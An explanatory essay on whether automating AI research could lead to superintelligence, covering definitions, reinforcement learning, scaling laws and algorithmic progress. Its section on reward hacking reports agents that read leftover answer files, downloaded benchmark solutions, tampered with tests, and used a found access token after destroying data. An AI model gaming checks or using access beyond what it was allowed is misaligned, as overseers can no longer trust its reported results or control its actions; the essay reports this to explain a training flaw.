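# Superintelligence from automating intelligent work, and how far current machine learning is from it

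## What superintelligence means and how automated work might lead to it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms even large groups of human experts on virtually all intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a typical person on most intellectual tasks. Since the mid-twentieth century, some mathematicians and philosophers have argued that AGI would lead to ASI. They usually reason that designing AI is intellectual work, so a machine good enough at such work could take over the work of improving itself. For decades this was speculation about machines nobody knew how to build, but it now concerns machine learning, an existing technology that already does some of the work of AI researchers.

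Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, loosely modelled on the strengths of connections between brain cells. These numbers are set by training rather than chosen by programmers. Training runs the network on many examples or attempts and adjusts the numbers slightly towards values that would have given a better result. Researchers compare the trained systems, called models, using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule. An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

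### Where the bar stands

Whether a machine counts as superintelligent depends on how the term is defined, as well as on what the machine can do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines AGI as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. Current models already surpass people in many respects, so the first AGI by this definition will be superhuman at many tasks.

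They set a much higher bar for ASI. On virtually every kind of task, the system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. It should also finish at least ten times faster. That means doing within a year what would take people at least 200,000 person-years, roughly the effort of a whole specialised research field over a decade. The imagined experts have only the technology and textbooks of 2010, because people become more capable as their tools improve, and a group with good enough tools could spend its ten years building an ASI and then hand it the problem.

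This rough bar is based on a theoretical measure, the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Nobody can calculate the score exactly for a real system, but it is useful here because it treats intelligence as a matter of degree, so a clear gap between AGI and ASI matters more than exactly where either one lies.

Older definitions compare the machine with individual people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His 2014 definition similarly requires an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The 1998 paper excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse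 than one brain does, such as holding a real-time conversation. Genewein and colleagues instead require ASI to outperform such communities, and they allow the ASI itself to be a collective of millions of running copies. A machine much smarter than every living scientist would therefore meet Bostrom's definitions but might not count as ASI under theirs, if a well-run field of 30,000 people could outdo it over a decade.

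Superhuman skill in a single domain does not meet either definition. Genewein and colleagues specifically exclude AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They also list more striking feats from 2026, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They still consider current models not general enough for AGI.

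Definitions of superintelligence require breadth partly because narrow skills generally don't help a system build better AI. AlphaGo's skill at Go, for example, is of no use for designing a better AlphaGo. Skill at AI research is the exception. A system that was superhuman at AI research and mediocre at everything else would not be an ASI, but it might build one.

### Good's inference and its descendants

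In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The mechanism that later writers took up comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. Muehlhauser traces it to a 1959 paper, but the classic statement is Good (1964), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965.

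Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His inference from there is very short:

- Designing machines is itself intellectual work.
- A machine of this kind would therefore do it better than any person, and could produce machines superior to itself.
- The result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left people far behind.

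He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first step seems sound, since the definition covers all intellectual activities, including machine design. The word "unquestionably" is harder to justify. A machine could surpass any one person at machine design without surpassing the team that built it, and it has to improve on the team's work. Even if it can, each further improvement may take more work than the one before. Whether the gains then grow or dwindle depends on facts about research that don't follow from the definition.

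B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He offered no evidence for that figure. His estimate amounts to a guess that human ability is no special barrier for engineers, and the modern argument still needs a similar assumption.

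In Bostrom's version, which became the best known, a single "seed AI" that can modify itself produces a smarter version, which produces a smarter one still, with each cycle faster than the last. In 2014 he used the term "crossover" for the point beyond which the system's own actions account for most of its further improvement.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler thinks this picture ties a plausible process to an unnecessary and difficult design. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues from the assumption that advances in AI will let people gradually automate and speed up all human tasks. The parts of AI research and development that people still do are human tasks, so under this assumption, advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all of AI research and development. His slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), extend the argument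 from automated research to "recursive technology improvement" and then to comprehensive AI services.

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft. Drexler's superintelligence is a growing collection of services, one of which is developing new services. This service fills the role that other writers give to a general mind, because in his account an intelligence is general if it has an open-ended ability to acquire new capabilities. He complains that definitions since Good's have confused learning with competence. People call a child intelligent for learning well and an expert intelligent for performing well. The two are hard to separate in humans, but software developers separate them routinely. They can release a fixed version of a system that no longer learns while a different process trains its successor. Improvement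 can therefore come from many tools across the research process, such as one that finds a better training algorithm and another that tests it, without any machine having to rewrite itself.

Drexler's examples in 2019 were modest, mainly automated searches for better network designs and training algorithms. People still had to define what to search through, and he expected that work, along with fundamental innovations, to depend on human insight for some time. His syllogism is valid, but its first premise covers *all* human tasks and already assumes the speed-up, so the argument doesn't establish how much faster research would go. Products have also turned out less specialised than his picture suggests, since one model may now translate, write software and prove theorems. This barely affects his main point, which is about where the improvement happens. Whether a collection of services counts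 as "superintelligence" is partly a matter of definition. It could qualify under the performance test of Genewein and colleagues, though Bostrom's 1998 definition might exclude it for being too much like a company.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (August 2021), Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy describes a related concept, AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He calls it PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, and it may be one system or many. He introduced the term partly to avoid arguments over AGI, since something narrower than AGI would be enough for his purposes.

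Karnofsky's mechanism depends more on the number of AI systems than on how brilliant each one is. New ideas make it possible to build more and better AI systems, which have more ideas. Today's computers do not start this loop because people still have to do some of the steps, and the human population grows slowly. If AI systems could do every step, their makers could add researchers by copying software. Karnofsky thinks recursive self-improvement (AI helping to produce better AI, which then helps more) might follow, but he does not rely on it to take AI beyond human ability. In his account, systems only as good as people at making more such systems could cause explosive progress.

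He imagines developers building PASTA by training separate systems to write papers, critique designs and check for errors, and others to allocate the work, though he admits that this sketch is radically oversimplified. PASTA has a narrower scope than AGI, but it has to automate nearly everything within that scope because, by his reasoning, any step that only people can do would still hold back the rest.

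### The argument in four premises

Put in terms of present technology, the argument has four premises:

1. Current methods can automate most intellectual tasks.
2. AI research is among those tasks.
3. Automated research speeds up AI progress enough to matter.
4. The process does not stop near human level.

Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, because "most" leaves room for exceptions. One exception could be choosing which problems to work on, which Drexler expected people to keep doing for some time. In premise 3, "enough to matter" means that ASI arrives years earlier than it would if people kept doing the research. Making AI progress a tenth faster would change little. Someone can accept that AI will do nearly all the research and still reject premise 3, for instance because experiments would have to wait for scarce computing power.

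On premise 4, Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least for collectives of AI systems, since more computing power lets operators run more copies at higher speed. They expect any ceiling to come from diminishing returns or hard limits on computing power, and see little reason why it should be at the human level.

Most of the conclusions grouped under the term "superintelligence" depend on only some of the four premises, though people often accept or reject all four together.

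| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| AI matches a typical person on most intellectual tasks | 1 |
| AI does most AI research | 1 and 2 |
| AI progress accelerates, though it may level off near human ability | 1, 2 and 3 |
| ASI arrives eventually, through steady scaling | 1 and 4 |
| ASI arrives soon after AGI, because AI improves AI | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

Some large effects need none of the four. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Even if the best models never improved again, the expensive tasks they can already do would become cheap.

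Rejecting premise 1 does not refute the whole argument either. AI research might be easier to automate than most intellectual work, because a computer can score many of its results. Automated researchers could then discover the methods that current systems lack. In that case, automated research would still lead to ASI, even though current methods were not enough for general intelligence.

Steady scaling is the route that doesn't depend on premise 3. Genewein and colleagues describe it as one of four pathways from AGI to ASI, along with new paradigms, large collectives of AI systems and recursive improvement, and they expect that several may operate at once. They estimate that over roughly the past decade, computing power per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year.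 Multiplying these factors and rounding down, they conclude that effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, grew tenfold a year. People did nearly all the research behind this growth. Another decade at the same rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion without automated researchers.

Whether that would be enough for ASI depends on how much capability improves with effective compute. If each equal step up in ability takes ten times the effective compute of the last, a decade would produce ten steps. Nobody knows how many steps separate AGI from a system that outperforms whole research fields. Spending also cannot grow 2.5-fold a year indefinitely. Premise 3 may matter most once budgets level off, because automated research could keep improving the algorithms.

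## How current methods learn to do a job

AI models acquire their abilities in stages. Each stage starts from the weights, the network's adjustable numbers, that the previous stage produced. Companies that sell the strongest models publish few details, but some teams release almost everything, including the Olmo team (*Olmo 3*, 2025) and the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). *K2-Horizon* documents six models, the largest of which comes close to some commercial models at office and programming tasks.

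### Predicting text and copying demonstrations

The first stage, pretraining, trains the network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. For a text of T tokens, training lowers the loss

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the weights and p_θ for the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 for the right token costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself supplies the answers. Predicting the next line of a proof or the output of a program takes more than grammar, so this one objective gives the network wide knowledge and some ability to reason.

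Pretraining usually needs far more data than the later stages, and it took most of the K2 Team's computing. The team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, and the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion. The loss falls fairly predictably as data and computing grow, a pattern researchers describe with scaling laws.

A pretrained model only continues text. If a user types a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on demonstrations, which pair requests with good responses. The loss has the same form as in pretraining but counts only the response tokens. The demonstrations must come from a person or another model that can already do the job.

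Demonstrations can teach very specific working habits. The K2 Team tested its largest model on tasks in a live computer terminal, where a command may run for minutes without printing anything. Before fine-tuning, the model sent interrupt or exit commands for five or more turns in a row in 11.6% of attempts. The team then fine-tuned it on examples, generated by other companies' models, in which the agent waited in 70% of such moments, and the loops almost disappeared. Learning by copying is efficient, but it doesn't directly train a model to do better than whoever it copies.

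### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning does not require demonstrations. The model attempts a task, and training makes whatever led to a good result more likely. When the score comes from an automatic check, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The check may compare the output with a known answer, run software tests or use a proof checker. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that in January 2025 DeepSeek applied this method directly to a pretrained model, without demonstrations, using simple rules to score accuracy and format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, helped make the method standard.

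DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. One step might go like this:

1. The model makes eight attempts at a programming task. They differ because the model draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities.
2. Software tests run on each attempt. Two attempts pass and earn a reward of 1, and six fail and earn 0.
3. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.
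4. Each attempt gets an "advantage", its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. That is about +1.73 for a pass and −0.58 for a failure.
5. The training program adjusts the weights so that the tokens of the passing attempts become more likely and those of the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

A success counts for more when successes are rare. If only one attempt in eight had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. The K2 Team discards such groups.

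The signal is crude because every token in an attempt gets the same +1.73, even though an attempt at a long task may contain tens of thousands of tokens, including mistakes that the model later corrected. *A Brief Overview* (2026) describes this as the credit assignment problem, since one number for the whole attempt does not show which tokens contributed to it. Training can distinguish useful moves from useless ones only over a great many attempts. For office tasks, the K2 Team used 2,048 attempts in each training batch. The Chinese model Kimi K3 practised in 51 million sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

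### Thinking time, tools and frozen weights

Developers normally freeze a model's weights after training. Every user gets the same weights, and whatever the model works out during one job is lost unless software saves it as text for the next job.

A model whose weights are fixed can still do better with more test-time compute, the computation used while it works on a problem. It can reason at length before answering, or make many attempts and choose one by a vote or a check. Reinforcement learning makes the extra length useful. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a small mathematics model whose responses averaged 6,504 tokens after reinforcement learning, twice as many as before. *DeepSeek-V4* offers three levels of effort, for which the developers trained specialist models with different penalties on length.

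The last part is tool use. A model produces only tokens, so agent software has to treat some of them as commands, run a search or a program, and add the result to the model's input. The model then continues, and this cycle may repeat hundreds of times. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the software also lets the model split a task among several copies of itself that work in parallel.

A model's success can depend heavily on how well it fits the software it works through. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the K2 Team's largest model succeeded 37.8% of the time before reinforcement learning, 46.1% after it and 70.2% after fine-tuning on demonstrations. The reinforcement learning had included no tasks of this kind, and the model had never practised with this software, which kept rejecting its badly formatted replies. Fine-tuning cut the rejections from 3.26 per attempt to 0.11. Much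 of the gain from fine-tuning therefore probably came from learning how to work in the terminal rather than from knowing more.

### Which jobs this can teach

The worked step shows that reinforcement learning can teach a job only if it is practical to run many attempts, success can be checked, and the model succeeds at least occasionally. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) quantify the last condition in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, a group of eight gives no signal when all succeed or all fail, which happens with probability q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸. This probability is 43% when q is one in ten and 66% when q is one in twenty. When q is one in a thousand, it is over 99%, so nearly all the computing is wasted.

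Progress came first in mathematics and programming because they meet all three conditions. Problems with known answers and programs with tests already exist in large numbers, a computer can run an attempt in minutes, and pretraining data contain so much mathematics and code that models can solve some problems from the start. By contrast, one attempt at running a school takes years, people disagree about what success is, and nobody can rerun the same year.

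Measured progress fits this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures draw heavily on mathematics and programming. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it has little data from before 2024. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

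When a model succeeds too rarely to learn from, developers can reward partial success. Mehta and colleagues gave a quarter of the full reward to a program that met 3 of 12 requirements, but nothing to one that broke a feature that had worked. Developers can also help the model reach its first success. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a little guidance from a teacher on problems the model always failed produced some successes, which reinforcement learning could then build on.

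### Work without an automatic check

A program can't grade most office work by comparing it with a right answer, although a person can say whether, for example, a market analysis is any good. The older solution is a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Developers now often use rubrics instead, which are lists of criteria that a judge model applies one by one. In *MatrixReward* (2026), for example, one model writes three to five weighted criteria for each request, and another grades eight responses against them. Experts can also write the criteria. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) argues that expert rubrics are useful for training because they reward partial success. On its hardest prompts, even the best model tested met every criterion only 40% of the time. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the model acts as its own judge, and reinforcement learning trains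 it both to respond and to judge.

Models can also be trained in simulated workplaces. The K2 Team gave its model 5,600 office tasks, each in a sandbox with documents and spreadsheets, and a judge model inspected the files the model submitted. For customer service tasks, another model played the customer, and a program checked whether the company's database ended up in the right state. Training on the office tasks raised the model's score on GDPval, a separate benchmark of professional tasks, from 45% to 59%.

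These methods allow models to be trained on more kinds of work, but a rubric rewards only what its writer thought to list and its judge can recognise. That may be enough for competent office work. The limit is more serious for work beyond the best experts, because it is unclear who could write the rubric or tell whether a response met it.

### When the check is wrong

A model can pass even an automatic check without doing the task, because the check tests for a sign of success rather than success itself. Researchers call this reward hacking. The K2 Team had another model review 500 passing attempts on Terminal-Bench, and it flagged 24 (4.8%). In some, the agent had read the expected answer in leftover files. In others it had downloaded the benchmark's own solution, and in two it had tampered with the tests. One agent accidentally destroyed the data it was supposed to recover, then found an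 access token, located the task in a public repository and used the official solution. Counting the flagged passes as failures lowers the tested model's score from 70.2% to 66.9%.

In training, the same behaviour does more harm, since a hacked pass gets the same +1.73 as a legitimate one. The K2 Team made this mistake itself when it put a token in its training sandboxes that also opened the team's private repositories, where agents could find solutions. Such a gap is easy to close once somebody notices it. Gaps that nobody notices are more worrying, and they should be more common where the check is another model's opinion.

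### Whether the gains carry over

The evidence so far suggests that skill at checkable work, such as mathematics and code, carries over partly to other work. If it carried over fully, training on mathematics and code might be enough to teach nearly every job, but with no carryover developers would have to build a training environment for each occupation.

Skills learned on some programming tasks transfer well to others. Mehta and colleagues trained an open model on 1,700 coding tasks and then tested it on six benchmarks. Its scores rose by 5 to 20 percentage points on all six, including two that used unfamiliar agent software. On a set of 20 very large projects, it finished five, up from one before training. Before training, its failed attempts on one benchmark had typically passed 86% of the required tests. Training seems to have taught it mainly to finish the job, for instance by checking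 every requirement, and that habit could be useful in other work. In an earlier experiment by the same group, training on office tasks alone raised a model's score on software repairs from 20.5% to 26.3%. All three researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data of this kind, so independent replication would help.

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects more cleanly by training copies of one small model with the same algorithm, on 5,000 prompts each, and changing only the prompts and the source of the reward.

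| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, with an answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Open-ended chat, with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics greatly improved programming but improved conversation less. Surprisingly, training on open-ended requests (last row), which have no correct answers to compare with, helped mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to recognize correct reasoning to some extent. Training with the answer checker still gave better results on the hardest competition problems. Their main model has only four billion parameters (weights), far fewer than the leading models.

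Other results are more mixed. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that training on mathematics helped in every other domain tested, while training on other domains did little for mathematics or made it slightly worse. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning lowered accuracy from 25.7% to 23.5% on a puzzle about assigning people to teams. Transfer does occur, but a developer who wants a model to do a particular job well still has good reason to train it on that job.

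### New abilities or old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only brings out those a model gained in pretraining. Much of the dispute concerns what happens when a model gets many tries. A model that solves a problem with probability p per try solves it at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a 1% chance per try becomes a 92% chance over 256 tries. In 2025 Yue and colleagues found that pretrained models, given enough tries, caught up with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning had mostly made existing solutions more frequent.

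Zhang and colleagues found similar signs inside the responses. On 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, reinforcement learning raised a small model's success rate per attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the original model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. This mixture scored 18.4%. Just forcing the original model to begin with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%. So the original model could carry out most of the steps and needed help with only a small number of decisions. A method that made it favour its own most likely solutions brought no gain on these problems, so it could not supply those decisions itself.

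Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use a simple calculation to argue that training can give a model new abilities. Suppose a task has five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It completes the task with probability 0.3⁵, about 0.24%. If training raises each step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7⁵, about 17%. They tested the idea by training models only on single operations in invented systems of algebra, and found that the models could then solve chains of operations they could not solve before.

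Given a thousand tries, the original model would probably have solved the five-step task too. But with twenty steps, its chance of success per try is about 3 in 100 billion, against 1 in 1,250 after training. No one would pay for enough tries to get a success from the original model, while the trained model succeeds often enough that further training can build on those successes. For long jobs, making each step more reliable therefore amounts to a new ability in practice, even if the original model could sometimes do each step.

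In more recent experiments, training also extended models' abilities beyond the pretrained model's practical reach. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable. Training for too long hid this gain in the average, because the model stopped solving other problems. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that trained agents stayed ahead of their pretrained versions as the number of tries grew. During the K2 Team's office training, the share of tasks that the model failed in all 32 attempts fell from 9.3% to 1.9%, although most of the improvement came from solving familiar kinds of task more reliably.

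Both sides describe something real, and the practical question is how far repeated training can go. Once a model can solve a task even once in a few dozen attempts, developers can use that task to train it. The model's abilities can therefore grow in steps, as long as developers keep supplying slightly harder tasks and reliable ways to check the results. AlphaZero progressed this way from random moves to superhuman play in board games by playing against itself. Self-play provided its opponents and the rules of each game determined who won, but for most other jobs people still have to build the tasks and the checks.

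## How compute, algorithms and data turn into capability

Every stage of training uses computing power, or compute. For pretraining, developers can predict fairly well how far extra compute will lower the loss, but they find it much harder to predict what a model with that lower loss will be able to do.

### The Chinchilla formula

Researchers count compute in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Pretraining a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade the size of the network against the amount of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best balance and fitted this formula to the results:

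L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can predict text with certainty. A/Nᵅ is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/Dᵝ is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. Both shrink as N and D grow, but each doubling removes less loss than the last.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase a model's parameters and its training text at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks and scored over 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

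The published constants later turned out to be inaccurate, because the fitting software had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a graph and obtained E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. With these values the formula gives:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | A/Nᵅ | B/Dᵝ | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
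| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |

Ten times the compute cuts the loss above E by a third, but the total loss by less than 3%. The typical probability the model gives the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. This gain compounds with each token, so the larger model would give the correct text of a 100-token passage nearly 200 times the probability that the smaller model would.

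The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now train smaller networks on much more text because smaller networks are cheaper to run. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimate that leading models exceed the ratio by up to 100 times. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated.

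### From loss to abilities

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little of that text is, say, long multiplication, so a model could learn to multiply without any visible change in the average. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them. On the others it fluctuated, showed no trend, jumped suddenly or got worse.

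Researchers call abilities that appear suddenly with scale "emergent", and they disagree about whether the suddenness is real. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that it comes from all-or-nothing scoring. In the five-step task from the previous section, for example, gradual improvement on each step would look like a sudden jump in success on the whole task. Du and colleagues replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) by rescoring two multiple-choice exams with measures that give partial credit, such as the probability the model assigned to the right answer. Even with partial credit, performance improved markedly only once the loss fell below a threshold. But the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis of more than 5,700 models that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks.

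For forecasting, it matters little who is right, since even gradual improvement can make a model suddenly useful. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. A developer can therefore often predict what a new model will be able to do from an existing model that has already reached the same loss. But no such model exists at the frontier, and the relationship between loss and abilities changes when the training data changes.

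### Effective compute

Effective compute treats better methods as if they were extra hardware. If new methods are three times as efficient as the old ones, a training run of 10²⁵ operations counts as 3 × 10²⁵.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, hardware investment by 2.5 and the contribution of algorithms by 3. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, before rounding. If investment stayed at its present level, effective compute would still grow by a factor of 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 a year. After five years, it would have grown about 1,800-fold instead of 180,000-fold.

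The calculation assumes the three factors are independent, so that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate if compute grew more slowly. Some evidence on algorithmic progress casts doubt on this.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To study how effective compute turns into capability, researchers need a measure of capability that works across many years. Single benchmarks don't last long enough, because models reach the top scores within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines 41 benchmarks. Many models have been tested on more than one benchmark, so Epoch AI can work out how hard the benchmarks are relative to each other and place all the models on one scale. A model scores higher if it does well on harder benchmarks. At its medium setting, for example, GPT-5 mini had an ECI of 142 and solved 78% of a set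 of competition mathematics problems but only 19% of the much harder FrontierMath.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If a gain in algorithmic efficiency is worth as much as the same gain in physical compute, their combined growth of 11.25 times a year adds about 16 points a year. With investment frozen, combined growth of 4.5 times a year would add about 10 points. The inputs must therefore grow exponentially for the index to rise steadily.

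The meaning of 15 points is less clear. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, because in both cases the size of the intervals depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. A steady rise in the index therefore doesn't show that ability is rising steadily. The ECI also covers only what benchmarks test, and it can't rank models that get nearly everything right, so it doesn't show how many points separate AGI from ASI.

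### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually collect data on the compute and performance of past models and attribute to algorithms whatever improvement compute doesn't explain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated this way that the compute needed for a given level of pretraining performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports that in 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed the rate was about fourfold a year.

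In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, including the stages after pretraining, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50 times. He also says that his 2024 study wrongly treated all developers as having equally good methods at any given time, and that correcting this could change its result a lot. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher range of 16 to 60 times. This range measures how quickly others can match a capability that some model has already reached, which may be easier than advancing the frontier because a later model can learn from an earlier one's outputs.

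The figure of tenfold a year seems too high if it refers only to inventions. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet Ho notes that their designs are fairly similar.

One possible explanation is that some inventions give larger gains at larger scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho's 2024 study implied for 2012–2023. They removed modern components from a small transformer, the network design behind most current language models, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most components each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of only 7.9.

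The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to the compute of leading models in 2023 gives an advantage of 352 times. Adopting Chinchilla's balance of parameters and text multiplies this by 3.7, and smaller improvements bring the total efficiency gain to about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. The transformer and the new balance account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. A developer who used only 10¹⁶ operations per model might have gained a factor of only 20 over the whole period.

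If this is right, part of what looks like algorithmic progress is growth in compute. Freezing investment would then slow the algorithmic factor too, and 4.5 times a year would be too optimistic. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a reason for doubt. Researchers may have developed methods that work well at large scale because budgets were growing, and they might look for different ones if budgets were flat. The extrapolation is also very large, since the largest networks in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the study leaves out reinforcement learning.

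### Better data as hidden progress

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that much of the supposed progress in algorithms came from better training data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge admits that he is arguing mainly from experience, and he proposed testing the claim by training old and new designs on both old and new data, with the same compute.

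Patel and Han did this with publicly available designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, so newer data also helped older designs.

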